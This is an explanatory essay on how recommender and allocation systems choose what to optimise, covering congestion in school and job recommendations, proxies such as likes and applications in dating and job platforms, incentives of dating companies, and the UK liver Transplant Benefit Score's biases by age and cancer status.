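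Even a perfect method couldn't place most of these pupils. Chiang and colleagues estimate that if everyone followed the advice, the 15 programmes could take 873 of the 4,982 eligible pupils without breaking the promise to High-rated applicants. Only 42 such matches had occurred that year, so the advice could add many, but exceeding 873 would require more places at good schools. The promise protects only applicants rated High. More than half of the recommended programmes had more applicants than places the year before, so a pupil who gets in because of an email may displace someone with lower odds, who isn't included in a count of successful recommendations.

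### Job advice at scale

The clearest evidence of congestion outside a simulation comes from Denmark. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 92,000 people, everyone in the country receiving unemployment benefit. All of them had to visit the public employment website at least once a week. Some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they were looking for, some saw suggestions for other occupations, some saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others.

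In regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice, advised job seekers worked and earned 8.5 to 9.5 percent more over the following year than the control group. In regions where more than three quarters received it, advised job seekers did no better than the control group. A comparison that ignored these regional differences would have shown a small overall effect.

The way the website chose its suggestions probably contributed. For each occupation, the researchers listed the five moves that unemployed workers had most often made successfully, and the website suggested up to three of them at a time. Job seekers from the same occupation therefore saw much the same few suggestions. Application records show that in regions where most people received advice, those who received it faced more competition from each other in the occupations they applied for. The control group didn't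 suffer and may even have gained, presumably because its members had fewer rivals in the occupations the others had left.

In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent such crowding from the start. Their experiment covered about 800,000 job seekers in France, and they emailed roughly 500,000 of them links to specific firms that were likely to hire. They chose the recommendations together to maximise the total number of people expected to find work. They assumed that each further application to a firm would be less likely to succeed, so they avoided sending too many people to the same one.

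The emails increased the rate at which people found short-term jobs by only 1 percent, mainly because few people followed the advice. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of job seekers applied to a recommended firm and that the emails accounted for only one percentage point of that. The recommendations were good, since an application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to the average firm on the site.

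Behaghel and colleagues also randomly varied how many recommendations each firm received, to see whether more applications lowered the success rate. More applications seemed to lower it, but the estimate is imprecise because the number of applications hardly changed. So the French experiment can't show how much the researchers' precautions against congestion helped. It does suggest that congestion depends heavily on how many people take the advice. Emails that most people ignore need little protection against crowding, but an AI assistant that applied for jobs on its users' behalf would need much more, because nearly all of its advice would turn into applications.

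### Limited signals

Caps and prices require the platform to predict who suits whom. A platform can instead let users show whom they especially want, but only a few times. When likes are unlimited, a man can like everyone, and a woman who receives sixty likes can't tell which are serious. A signal he can send only twice is more informative, because sending it to her means not sending it to someone else. It can also reduce crowding, since a man who doubts his chances with the most popular woman has a reason to send his signal to someone else.

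The economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle tested this at a Korean dating company by letting participants attach a "virtual rose" to a few of their proposals. Recipients were more likely to accept proposals with a rose. The effect came mainly from recipients less sought-after than the sender, who might otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious.

Some apps already ration likes, though partly to make money. According to Chen and colleagues, SweetRing let men without a subscription like up to 5 women in 12 hours, while male subscribers could like 15 women and women could like 40 men. Users could also buy more likes. Selling extra likes makes each one a weaker signal of interest, because it may reflect how much money a man has rather than how much he wants to meet a particular woman.

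Roses, like job applications, would be a misleading record of people's preferences to train a model on, because men may save them for women they think will accept.

### Whether caps deny people their best options

A user might reasonably object that a cap hides someone's best option to make things easier for others. A man whose ideal partner has reached her limit for the day will see his second or third choice instead, without being told.

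Part of the answer is that the cap doesn't create the shortage. Grace has time for one or two new men whatever the app does, and a school has the same number of places however many pupils hear about it. An option that the software recommends to everyone is worth less to each person than it appears. In the Danish regions where most job seekers received advice, the advice didn't benefit them on average.

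In the CoupLink simulation, though, men got fewer dates under the cap, and some of the lost dates might have led to relationships. The software shows a popular woman to a limited number of men, choosing those with the highest dating rates, so it leaves out the men predicted to have less chance with her. That would be a good rule if the predictions were accurate for each pair, but the speed-dating study suggests that attraction specific to a pair is very hard to predict. The cap will therefore sometimes hide a woman from the man in the queue she would have liked most.

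This matters less if he has another way to find her. CoupLink also has a search function, and New York families can look up and rank any programme, including ones the city didn't recommend. The objection is much stronger on an app that shows only one profile at a time and has no search, because users can't find anyone the software hides from them. A designer could answer it by adding a search function or a few signals that get past the cap.

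A designer who limits recommendations also has to decide who gets them. CoupLink's rule favours the pairs most likely to succeed, which probably helps men who are already popular. New York's rule favours pupils with few or no other options. Bronx Latin was the only eligible school in the Bronx, and some pupils lived in areas where nobody had another eligible option. When Chiang and colleagues simulated the limits but gave out recommendations without regard to who else had received one, 9 pupils from those areas got into the school. When they spread the recommendations over as many pupils as possible, 25 did. Pupils from areas with other options did not lose out, because the software told them about other programmes, and more of them got into one.

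## Clicks, likes, applications and hires as substitutes for welfare

A cap like CoupLink's spreads mutual likes over more people, but it counts a mutual like that leads to a marriage the same as one that leads to only two messages. Most recommenders have a similar limitation, whether they learn from clicks, likes, applications or hires.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart pantry" that monitors what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't stop eating from an open bag of Doritos, so they used to buy only small bags. The pantry's software detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones. It predicts the owner's eating very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

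Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The target differs from the aim because the aim depends on something in a person's mind, such as a preference, and designers have to work backwards to it from behaviour.

They also describe an audit of Facebook. For white users in the United States, the news feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, even after the researchers accounted for how much the content interested the user. The reverse held for Black users. When asked what they wanted to see, people valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends didn't show the same bias. Kleinberg et al. think this is because people scroll through a feed almost automatically but give some thought to whom they befriend. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

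Swiping through dating profiles is probably closer to scrolling than to choosing friends. Match Group's dating app Hinge warns users that if they skip a profile too quickly, its software may treat that person, and others like them, as not a match.

Behaviour can be a misleading measure of welfare even when people choose carefully. Suppose a nurse applies for two jobs, one that she thinks is barely worth an hour of form-filling and another that she thinks would change her life. The database records both applications in the same way. They show that she thought both jobs were worth applying for, but a recommender that has to choose which one to show her also needs a measure of how much she values each.

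### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

Bied and colleagues work out what a recommender should maximise if job seekers behave like this nurse. Suppose applying costs her k in time and effort, and a rejection costs her a further R in disappointment. If she applies, she gets the job with probability p, and she would then be better off by G than if she had kept looking. Applying is worthwhile if

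p × G > k + (1 − p) × R, which is the same as G > (k + R)/p − R

The right-hand side is her threshold, which rises steeply as her chance of being hired falls. If k and R are both 1, a job must offer a gain of at least 3 when that chance is 50 percent and at least 39 when it is 5 percent.

Let D be the job's surplus, the amount by which its usual value to someone like her exceeds this threshold. D can be negative. Individual tastes vary in ways the software can't predict, so her own surplus is D plus a random amount. Bied and colleagues assume this amount follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with spread s. She applies if her own surplus is positive, which has probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/s)).

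If she sees the job and doesn't apply, she has gained nothing. If she applies, her expected gain is p times her surplus. The value of showing her the job is therefore p times her average surplus, counting every negative surplus as zero. One can find that average by adding up, over every positive amount x, the probability that her surplus exceeds x. For the logistic distribution, the sum is s × log(1 + e^(D/s)), using the natural logarithm, which gives

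value = p × s × log(1 + e^(D/s))

This is an expected-surplus index, a score that combines how much a person would gain from a match with the chance of getting it. The table shows the score for three jobs, with s = 1.

| | Hiring chance if she applies (p) | Surplus (D) | Chance she applies | Chance she applies and gets the job | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
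| Job B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Job C | 0.9 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

A recommender that predicts applications will rank A first, although she will almost certainly not get it. One that predicts which applications succeed will rank C first because she could easily get it, although she probably doesn't want it. The index scores B much higher than either.

A recommender that predicts hires might also choose B, if it multiplies the chance that she applies by the chance that she then gets the job. But it could choose wrongly if there were a fourth job with a hiring chance of 0.3 and a surplus of 2. She is less likely to end up in that job than in B (0.26 against 0.31), yet its value is higher, at 0.64, because she would gain much more if she got it. A hire counts the same whether she settles for the job or is delighted with it.

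The index depends on the strong assumptions that job seekers know their own chances and don't become choosier when the recommendations improve. It also leaves out employers' interests. Because it infers the surplus from applications, it corrects for the threshold but not for applications that are a poor guide to the applicant's welfare. If people apply on impulse, or for jobs they will hate, the index will overstate the value of those jobs.

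It also ignores congestion, as Bied and colleagues acknowledge. B is worth 0.49 only if her hiring chance stays at 0.5. If the recommender shows B to so many people that her chance falls below about 0.16, she would be better off seeing A. The actual cutoff is higher, because a lower hiring chance also raises her threshold and so reduces her surplus.

### Two experiments with French job seekers

Bied and colleagues ran their experiments in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. They started with two scores, one for stated preferences and one for predicted hires. In the preference score, occupation and its associated skills each have about a third of the weight, distance has a tenth, and the lowest wage the job seeker would accept has less than 7 percent. The hiring score comes from a neural network trained to rank the job each person got above other vacancies.

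These scores rank jobs very differently. Among job seekers in transport and logistics, who had almost 19,000 vacancies to choose from, the vacancy with a person's highest hiring score ranked 2,027th on average by preference score, and the one with the highest preference score ranked 4,403rd by hiring score.

In March 2022, the team emailed 102,314 job seekers, of whom 18,947 took part in the survey. Each participant saw ten vacancies, ranked in one of five ways: by preference, by hiring score, or by one of three mixtures. To make a mixture, the software took a shortlist of vacancies that did well on either score, kept the quarter, half or three quarters with the best hiring scores, and sorted those by preference. The team also varied whether star ratings appeared beside the top two vacancies, which made ten groups.

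People clicked on 4.2 percent of vacancies under the preference score. The hiring score raised this by 0.46 percentage points and the half-and-half mixture by 0.64. People also rated the mixture's top two vacancies highest, at about 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the preference score. People applied to 0.45 percent of vacancies under the preference score. The hiring score raised this by 0.07 percentage points and the mixture by about the same amount, but only the hiring score's effect was statistically significant, and only weakly.

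Bied and colleagues conclude that combining the preference score and the hiring score works better than using either alone. Their experiment shows that the preference score alone is a poor guide. The evidence that the combination beats the hiring score alone is weaker, because the difference in clicks is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

The team then built new models and tested them in June 2023. They invited 150,000 people, and 30,973 took part. The test had fifteen groups, which covered six rankings and several ways of explaining them. One new model predicted applications. A combined model predicted hires, using the application model's score and the separate parts of the preference score as inputs. The team also tried an equal mixture of the combined model and the preference score, and a more standard machine-learning method for predicting hires.

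The table shows each ranking's extra clicks and applications over the preference score, in percentage points. The last column gives the estimated value of each ranking's recommendations according to the index, where the best possible list is 100.

| Vacancies ranked by | Extra clicks | Extra applications | Estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference score | – | – | 24 |
| Hiring score | 0.75 | 0.09 | 63 |
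| Standard hiring model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 61 |
| Mixture of combined model and preference score | 1.14 | 0.22 | 73 |
| Predicted applications | 1.28 | 0.38 | 83 |
| Combined model | 1.17 | 0.29 | 91 |

People applied for about 0.3 percent of the vacancies that the preference score recommended, and the application model and the combined model roughly doubled that rate. All the increases are statistically significant except the hiring score's effect on applications.

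### How close the rankings came to the best possible list

Before calculating the values in the last column, Bied and colleagues checked whether applicants behave as the model assumes. Because rankings were randomly assigned to people, the researchers could estimate how applications respond to both scores. People applied more when a vacancy suited their preferences and when they had a better chance of getting it. On these estimates, a vacancy with a 2 percent hiring chance attracts as many applications as one with a 6 percent chance only if its preference score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5 to 0.8 higher.

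The next step was to estimate two probabilities for each vacancy: that the person would apply, and that an application would succeed. The index needs nothing else, because with s = 1 it can also be written as

value = −p × log(1 − chance of applying)

The researchers then identified the ten vacancies that would have scored highest for each person and compared every ranking with that list. The combined model came within 10 percent of the maximum, the application model came within 20 percent, and the preference score reached only a quarter of it.

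The inversion problem was modest here. A designer who predicted only applications would have lost about a sixth of the possible value, partly because applications already reflect hiring chances to some extent. The formula also becomes simpler when the chance of applying is below 1 percent. The value of a vacancy is then almost exactly the chance that the person applies and gets the job, and the size of her surplus hardly matters.

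Bied and colleagues warn that ranking by applications may do much worse where recommendations have a stronger effect on what people apply for. An AI agent that applied for almost everything on its user's behalf would be an extreme case, because its applications would reveal almost nothing about which jobs she wanted.

The values in the table are also less certain than they look. The model estimates about one hire per 10,000 recommendations, and participants received about 310,000 recommendations, so its hiring probabilities rest on only around thirty hires. The model also estimates that the combined ranking more than tripled the chance of a hire compared with the preference score, but in the raw counts the combined ranking produced no more hires. The sample is too small to tell which is right, and Bied and colleagues say that detecting such differences directly from hires would take a vastly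 larger one.

The comparison may also favour the application model, because its score was the main input to the estimate of who would apply, and that estimate determines the value. Everybody in the experiments received some kind of list, so the results can't show whether the recommendations helped people find work at all.

Still, a designer can use the main result even if the exact estimates are uncertain. The preference score did badly on clicks, ratings and applications in both experiments, even though it used what people had told the employment service they wanted. A list of very desirable jobs with a 2 percent chance of success isn't much use to someone who finds rejection painful and has limited time to write applications.

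### From a swipe to a relationship

Dating apps have the same problem, but with more steps. A like may lead to a match, then to messages, a date and perhaps a relationship. Each step is closer to what most users want, but it happens later and to fewer people, and the steps after messaging happen outside the app. The steps that the app records in large numbers take the least effort, so a like shows only that someone was at least slightly interested.

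The records of the Japanese marriage platform IBJ show where couples drop out. Otani finds that fewer requests ended in engagement after women in their thirties had a birthday, and that the loss occurred early. The number of meetings per request fell by about 17 percent, but once two people had met, they were as likely to continue as before. About 22 percent of the decline in requests that led to dating arose because more requests came from older men, whose requests succeed less often. A designer who had data only on likes and marriages would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether to change the introductions or the advice that couples get after they meet.

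Most apps know much less. Justin McLeod, Hinge's founder, told VentureBeat that it was "kind of crazy" that dating apps could track people only as far as a match, when most matches never become dates. In 2018, Hinge introduced a survey called "We Met" to fill this gap. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, the app waits a few days after two people exchange phone numbers, then asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. If someone doesn't want a second date, the software considers that in later recommendations. Global Dating Insights' *‘We Met’ Gives Hinge Feedback on Users’ First Dates* reports that McLeod called a great date the strongest signal that the app had come close to a user's type.

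This survey is a much better measure than a like, but it covers only people who exchange numbers in the app and choose to answer. Someone who has fallen in love or had a miserable evening may not answer. Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90 percent of members said their first dates were great and 72 percent wanted a second one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 percent had a great first date but didn't want a second. The 72 percent is also a share of individuals, so it doesn't show how often both people wanted to meet again.

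An app can collect data on dates without optimising for them. Hinge says its current system learns from likes and matches and aims to show people who are likely to be interested in each other. When Hinge (2025) announced that a new deep-learning model was better at predicting "mutual compatibility", the result it gave was a double-digit increase in matches. More matches might well mean more good dates, but they might also mean that the software had become better at finding people who like almost everyone.

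Hinge seems to recognise the inversion problem, at least in its advice to users. It says that it can't tell what they want if they send too many likes, and that it has too little information if they send very few. In effect, Hinge is asking users to raise their threshold for sending a like so that each like means more.

Tinder's main measures don't track what happens after users talk in the app. In a release about the end of 2025, Match Group said that its investments in Tinder were "improving real-world outcomes", and cited a 4 percent rise in Sparks Coverage, the share of users who have a sustained exchange of messages. Sustaining an exchange takes more effort than a like, so it is probably a better proxy for welfare. But the measure only covers messages within the app, so two people who swap numbers after a few messages and later marry could count for less than two who chat for a month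 and never meet.

### Whether dating companies profit from keeping users single

A company might also choose a proxy because it is good for business. In *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018) start from the worry that a matchmaker may hold back its best service so that customers stay longer and pay more.

A hypothetical example shows when this would pay. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, roughly what Match Group earns from each paying user. Every month, a subscriber has a 5 percent chance of leaving with a partner and a 15 percent chance of giving up, so on average she stays for five months and pays $100. If better software doubles her chance of finding a partner to 10 percent a month, she stays for four months on average and pays $80, and the company loses a fifth of its revenue from her.

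The usual reply is that happy couples are good advertising. McLeod denied that Hinge steers people towards paid accounts, telling Fortune (2024) that "overall user growth is the lifeblood of our company" and that the app grows faster when it helps people get more dates. This reply can hold in the invented example, where 40 percent of subscribers leave with a partner with the better software, compared with 25 percent with the other version. If each subscriber who leaves with a partner brings in one new subscriber, and the new subscribers behave in the same way, the company earns $133 per original subscriber with either version. If they bring in more than one each, the better software is more profitable.

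The company's incentive to match people quickly therefore depends largely on how many give up. If nobody did, every subscriber would stay until she found a partner, and doubling her chances each month would halve what she paid on average without producing more couples to recommend the app. When most people leave in frustration, the company has less to lose from matching them quickly and more to gain in reputation.

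In theory, competition doesn't always improve matching, even though users can switch to an app that works better. Wu and colleagues find that when customers are patient, competing matchmakers also choose ineffective technology. A large pool of users makes an app more attractive, which gives companies another reason to keep people in it. Wu and colleagues also find that when customers value the service highly, a company with more power over prices offers worse matching.

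*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (Wittbrodt, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result. In its model, a monopoly platform sells access to different groups of potential partners. Users are either more or less desirable, and two desirable people gain especially from being together. The platform earns most by introducing people to others of their own type, and every meeting between two available people then leads to a match. Making the cheap option worse would not push desirable users to pay for the expensive one, because it would mean mixing the groups so that the cheap option's less desirable buyers met more desirable people. A desirable user would then find the cheap option more tempting and be less willing to pay extra. These results hold even if users pay only while they are single.

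Wittbrodt's basic model fixes how often people meet, though, so it doesn't cover critics' suspicion that apps slow down introductions. When the platform can also control the speed, it sometimes slows down meetings for less desirable users to make the cheap option worse. Excluding them altogether may also be profitable. The result also requires less desirable users to be willing to pair up with each other. If they hold out for someone better, keeping them single for longer can be profitable because they remain available to meet more desirable people.

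So theory shows that the conflict of interest is possible but not inevitable, and the public data don't settle how serious it is. In early 2026, Match Group had 5 percent fewer paying users than a year before, but it earned 10 percent more from each, and its revenue grew. A company can evidently lose customers for some time without losing money. But Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) reports that worldwide revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time, as more users grew tired of swiping. We would expect such a fall if a poor reputation eventually hurts the whole industry.

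According to Match Group's *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026), Hinge's revenue rose by 22 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of people using Tinder each day fell by 4 percent. If Hinge makes better matches, this supports McLeod's argument. But Hinge was also expanding into new countries, and its revenue would also grow if it had only become better at selling subscriptions.

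A company's paid features give some indication of its incentives. Hinge's most expensive subscription costs nearly $300 a year and, as Fortune describes it, includes "enhanced recommendations" and shows the subscriber's profile to other people sooner. Hinge says that paid features shouldn't limit whom anyone can meet, and that some would stop working if everyone had them. For example, if all users could set unlimited dealbreakers, everyone would have fewer potential matches. That is a reasonable defence of rationing dealbreakers and early exposure, since not everyone can appear first, but it doesn't explain why better recommendations should cost extra. A better prediction of mutual interest also helps the other person, and a company that charges for it has a reason to keep the free version worse.

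The conflict is also weaker when success doesn't make people leave. Many users of Grindr, an app for gay men, want to keep meeting new people, so a good match needn't end a subscription. But Marketplace reports that fewer than 10 percent of Grindr's users pay, and they provide more than 80 percent of its revenue. An app in this position has a strong reason to judge its recommender by how well it serves the small minority who pay.

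A company could learn a lot by using a recommender optimized for second dates in some cities and one optimized for time in the app in others, then comparing how many users leave with a partner and how much users pay. It would have to assign whole cities for the same reason that CoupLink switched whole regions. Until somebody publishes such a result, neither the companies' assurances nor their critics' suspicions deserve much confidence.

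### What AI matchmakers say they optimise

Several new services say that AI lets them avoid these problems. The best known is Overtone, which McLeod left Hinge to start (Fortune, 2025). Overtone describes itself as a voice-based matchmaking service that uses AI and relationship science to offer a few carefully chosen introductions. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) quotes a statement in which McLeod, who ran Hinge for more than a decade, says Overtone will have no "opaque, algorithmic feeds trained on split-second impulses". That is a fair description of the inversion problem.

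Overtone has explained what it rejects more clearly than what it will maximise. In August 2026 it had a waiting list, plans to launch in a few places later in the year, and $18 million from investors, including Match Group. It had published few details of how the service would work, and it had no customers, so it could not yet have any results.

Another service, Known, already arranges dates. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who spent about fifteen minutes telling an AI voice about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, she received one match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. The man wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay the $15 Known charges to meet.

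One disappointed customer isn't evidence that the service doesn't work, but her experience shows what an interview can and can't add. An interview lets people explain what they want at some length, without reacting to a photo. That avoids split-second choices, but people still don't always know what they respond to. A spoken interview may capture something that the speed-dating questionnaires missed. Known could test this by introducing some people at random and checking whether its chosen pairs are more likely than the random ones to want a second date. It would have to give the written summary to both groups or neither, to rule out the self-fulfilling effect that OkCupid found.

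A company that charges for each date earns less per customer when its matching improves, much as it would with a monthly subscription, although it earns nothing from endless swiping. Suppose each date costs $15. If one date in ten leads to a relationship, a customer who keeps trying will buy ten dates on average, for $150. If better matching makes it one in five, she will buy five, for $75. A fee due only when a couple got engaged would reward successful matches, but the company would need a way to find out about engagements, as IBJ does through its contracts.

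Established apps are also adding AI. Grindr's new Edge subscription costs $120 a month, compared with $15 to $50 for most such upgrades. According to Marketplace, Edge evaluates how compatible profiles are and recommends dates. Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, compares it to a concierge and says the company chose the price to attract more premium members.

LoveActually, a smaller company, makes the boldest promise. In *We built an AI matchmaker that optimizes for relationships, not swipes*, its chief technology officer, writing as Clark, argues that most apps optimise for engagement and that their real problem is the poor quality of the information in profiles. Better information could help, but to optimise for relationships in the usual sense, a company needs records of which introductions led to relationships. A new company has few introductions and has to wait months or years to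 see how they turn out. Until then its software must be optimising for something else, such as how similar two people's answers are or how a language model rates them as a couple.

The most concrete outcome available in 2026 comes from a dating app run by Tokyo's government. According to SEXTECHGUIDE, 285 couples who met through it have married. The city wants more marriages, so it has no reason to keep users single, and it counts the result it wants. The count would be more informative alongside the number of people who joined, and still more so with an estimate of how many of them would have married anyway.

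## Predicted benefit in organ allocation

A transplant registry records when each patient joined the list, received an organ and died. Designers of organ allocation systems can therefore predict survival itself, rather than clicks or applications as on a dating or job site. They still have to choose which measure of survival to maximise and how many years to count.

### Need, utility and benefit

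The liver service chose between three aims: need, utility and benefit. Under need, the organ goes to the patient who would die soonest without it. Under utility, it goes to the patient who would live longest with it, and under benefit, to the patient whose life it would extend the most. In an example with three invented patients, a different patient receives the organ under each aim.

| | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain |
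| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amir | 0.25 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Beth | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Carl | 6 | 16 | 10 |

Need picks Amir, utility picks Carl and benefit picks Beth.

The British Liver Trust sets out the arguments for and against each aim. Need is easy to understand, and most national schemes use it. Doctors can predict which patients are most likely to die waiting, but those patients may not live as long after a transplant. Utility gives livers to people who will use them for a long time, but more of the sickest patients die. It also ignores that someone like Carl would have lived for years without a transplant. Benefit corrects for this, but it requires two forecasts for every patient, and the charity considers it the hardest aim to check.

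In 2018, Britain began allocating livers by predicted benefit instead of need. Before then, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, the transplant service offered livers to centres by region, and patients within each centre were ranked by estimated need. Need was usually measured by UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected the new method to add life-years and reduce deaths on the waiting list. These goals can conflict, since giving the liver to Amir prevents the most imminent death but giving it to Beth adds the most years.

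### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

The score uses two kinds of survival model, one for patients on the waiting list and one for patients after a transplant. For each patient, the models estimate the chance of being alive on each future day. Adding up those chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive in that period, and the score is the difference:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive within five years with this liver − expected days alive within five years without a transplant

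Five years is about 1,826 days, so nobody can score more than that. A patient who was certain to live for five years with the liver and to die after 100 days without it would score 1,726.

The first term, expected survival with a transplant, varies little. According to the British Liver Trust, doctors expect everyone on the list to live at least five years after a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues report that about 85 percent of recipients do, which makes the first term about 4.5 of the five years for most groups. The score is then roughly 4.5 years minus expected survival without a transplant, so the highest scores go to the people likely to die soonest without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, even though its main selling point was that it accounted for survival after the transplant.

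The designers capped the prediction at five years because they lacked longer data. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned them that the cap would understate what younger patients gain, because it ignores every year of life after the fifth. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a 2024 paper by the score's developers lists the cap as a limitation but doesn't mention this effect.

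### Why older patients score higher

Researchers measured the effect using records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's liver transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. They calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to qualify for the list. These are the median predictions for two age groups, in days.

| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive within five years, with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
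| Alive within five years, without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

The older group's predicted gain is nearly twice as large. Of the 624-day difference between the groups, only 26 days come from survival after the transplant. The other 598 come from the prediction that older patients will die much sooner without one. (The median scores, 1,317 and 706, differ by 611 rather than 624 because the median of a difference is not exactly the difference between two medians.)

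The older patients were no sicker than the younger ones by the usual measure, UKELD, which had a median of 56 in both groups. The minimum UKELD for joining the list is 49. Yet an older patient could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

A longer horizon can reverse the order. Suppose Joan, who is 65, would live 9 months without a transplant and 12 years with one. Kate, who is 30, would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. The table uses these invented lifespans to show how many years each woman gains if the score stops counting after a given time.

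| Years counted | Joan's gain | Kate's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.25 | 7 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 12 |
| No limit | 11.25 | 27 |

Joan stays ahead of Kate until the cap exceeds 14.25 years. As long as both women would outlive the cap, raising it adds the same amount to each woman's score, so Joan keeps her lead of 2.25 years. Raising the cap from five years to ten would therefore not help Kate. To help her, the service would need to predict survival well beyond ten years, which is much harder.

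### Why cancer appeared to lengthen life

The score's second flaw was that it predicted that, without a transplant, patients with liver cancer would survive longer than otherwise identical patients who had no cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought this flaw to wider attention.

This happened because the service used a separate model for each group, based on different sources of data. Suppose two men have the same age and test results, but the second also has a tumour. The model for patients without cancer might predict that the first man will live 400 days without a transplant, while the cancer model predicts 900 for the second. If each would live 1,600 of the next 1,826 days with a transplant, the first man scores 1,200 and the second scores only 700 because he has a tumour.

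Each model could look reasonable on its own, because the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. To find the problem, someone had to put the same patient through both models. Narayanan and colleagues compare it to a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatic patients did do better in that model's data, but this was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care.

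In the liver scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues argued in a reply that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts a longer life for a patient when cancer is added to his record.

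The service re-estimated the models in October 2022 to correct this, but the age effect remained. NHS Blood and Transplant also reports that in May 2023 it set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero, after its monitoring committee discussed it.

Some of the age effect might have a cause like the one in the asthma example. If doctors used to find livers for young patients as soon as those patients deteriorated, few of them would have died waiting, and a model could underestimate their risk of dying without a transplant. The Edinburgh researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the predictions, but they don't show how large the error might be.

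### The case for the score

The best argument for the score is that it directed livers to people who were dying without them. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients, short-term mortality on the waiting list fell, and death rates became similar across ages. This suggests that older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting.

The service's own figures show a less steady improvement. In the three years of data before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 6 to 12 percent since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly, which is mildly reassuring, since giving more livers to older patients might have lowered it. But the scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, together with a better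 measure of need, explains why fewer people died.

The cap is also easier to defend because long-range forecasts are poor. For American heart transplants, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built one model of how long patients survive on the waiting list and another of how long a transplanted heart lasts. When predicting which of two patients would last longer, where guessing is right 50 percent of the time, the waiting-list model was right 73 percent of the time and the transplant model only 60 percent, which they say is on a par with the best available. A liver score that counted thirty years of life would depend much more on forecasts of survival after transplant, the less accurate kind.

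Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant also rejects this claim. It replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 by other routes.

These figures show that "impossible" is wrong, but they don't show that young adults are getting a fair share. Allocation by the score led to about 330 transplants a year over the life of the scheme. Young adults received 133 in three years, which is about 44 a year, or roughly one in eight. Judging whether that is too few would require knowing how many young adults were waiting and how ill they were.

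About two thirds of the young recipients got their livers some other way. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped stay outside the national scheme, and doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose who gets them. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement by a charity for people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, calls this route a lifeline because it lets doctors make up for the score. Younger patients are therefore protected from the formula partly because many livers are allocated without it.

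A lifetime measure would raise its own question of fairness, because it would put many people in their sixties behind younger patients who could safely wait. Some people would accept that, and the patient group argued in 2015 that the young have not yet had the chance to live their lives. Trivedi said that patients found the existing bias especially unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through habits such as drinking. Survival data can't settle either argument. Narayanan and colleagues don't object to maximising life-years as such, but they think the public should make that choice openly, rather than the service adopting it merely because life-years are easy to calculate.

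### The 2025 review

The Financial Times investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. She found that her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and that she couldn't appeal. When charities responded to the service's review in April 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to publish it in a form patients could understand.

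The review committee's draft report that September went further. According to PSC Support's response, it recommended replacing the benefit score with one based on need. The new score would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and would not use age as an "unadjusted variable". Patients with certain diagnoses would get standard extra points. Patients could appeal against their priority, and a public tool would let people calculate scores.

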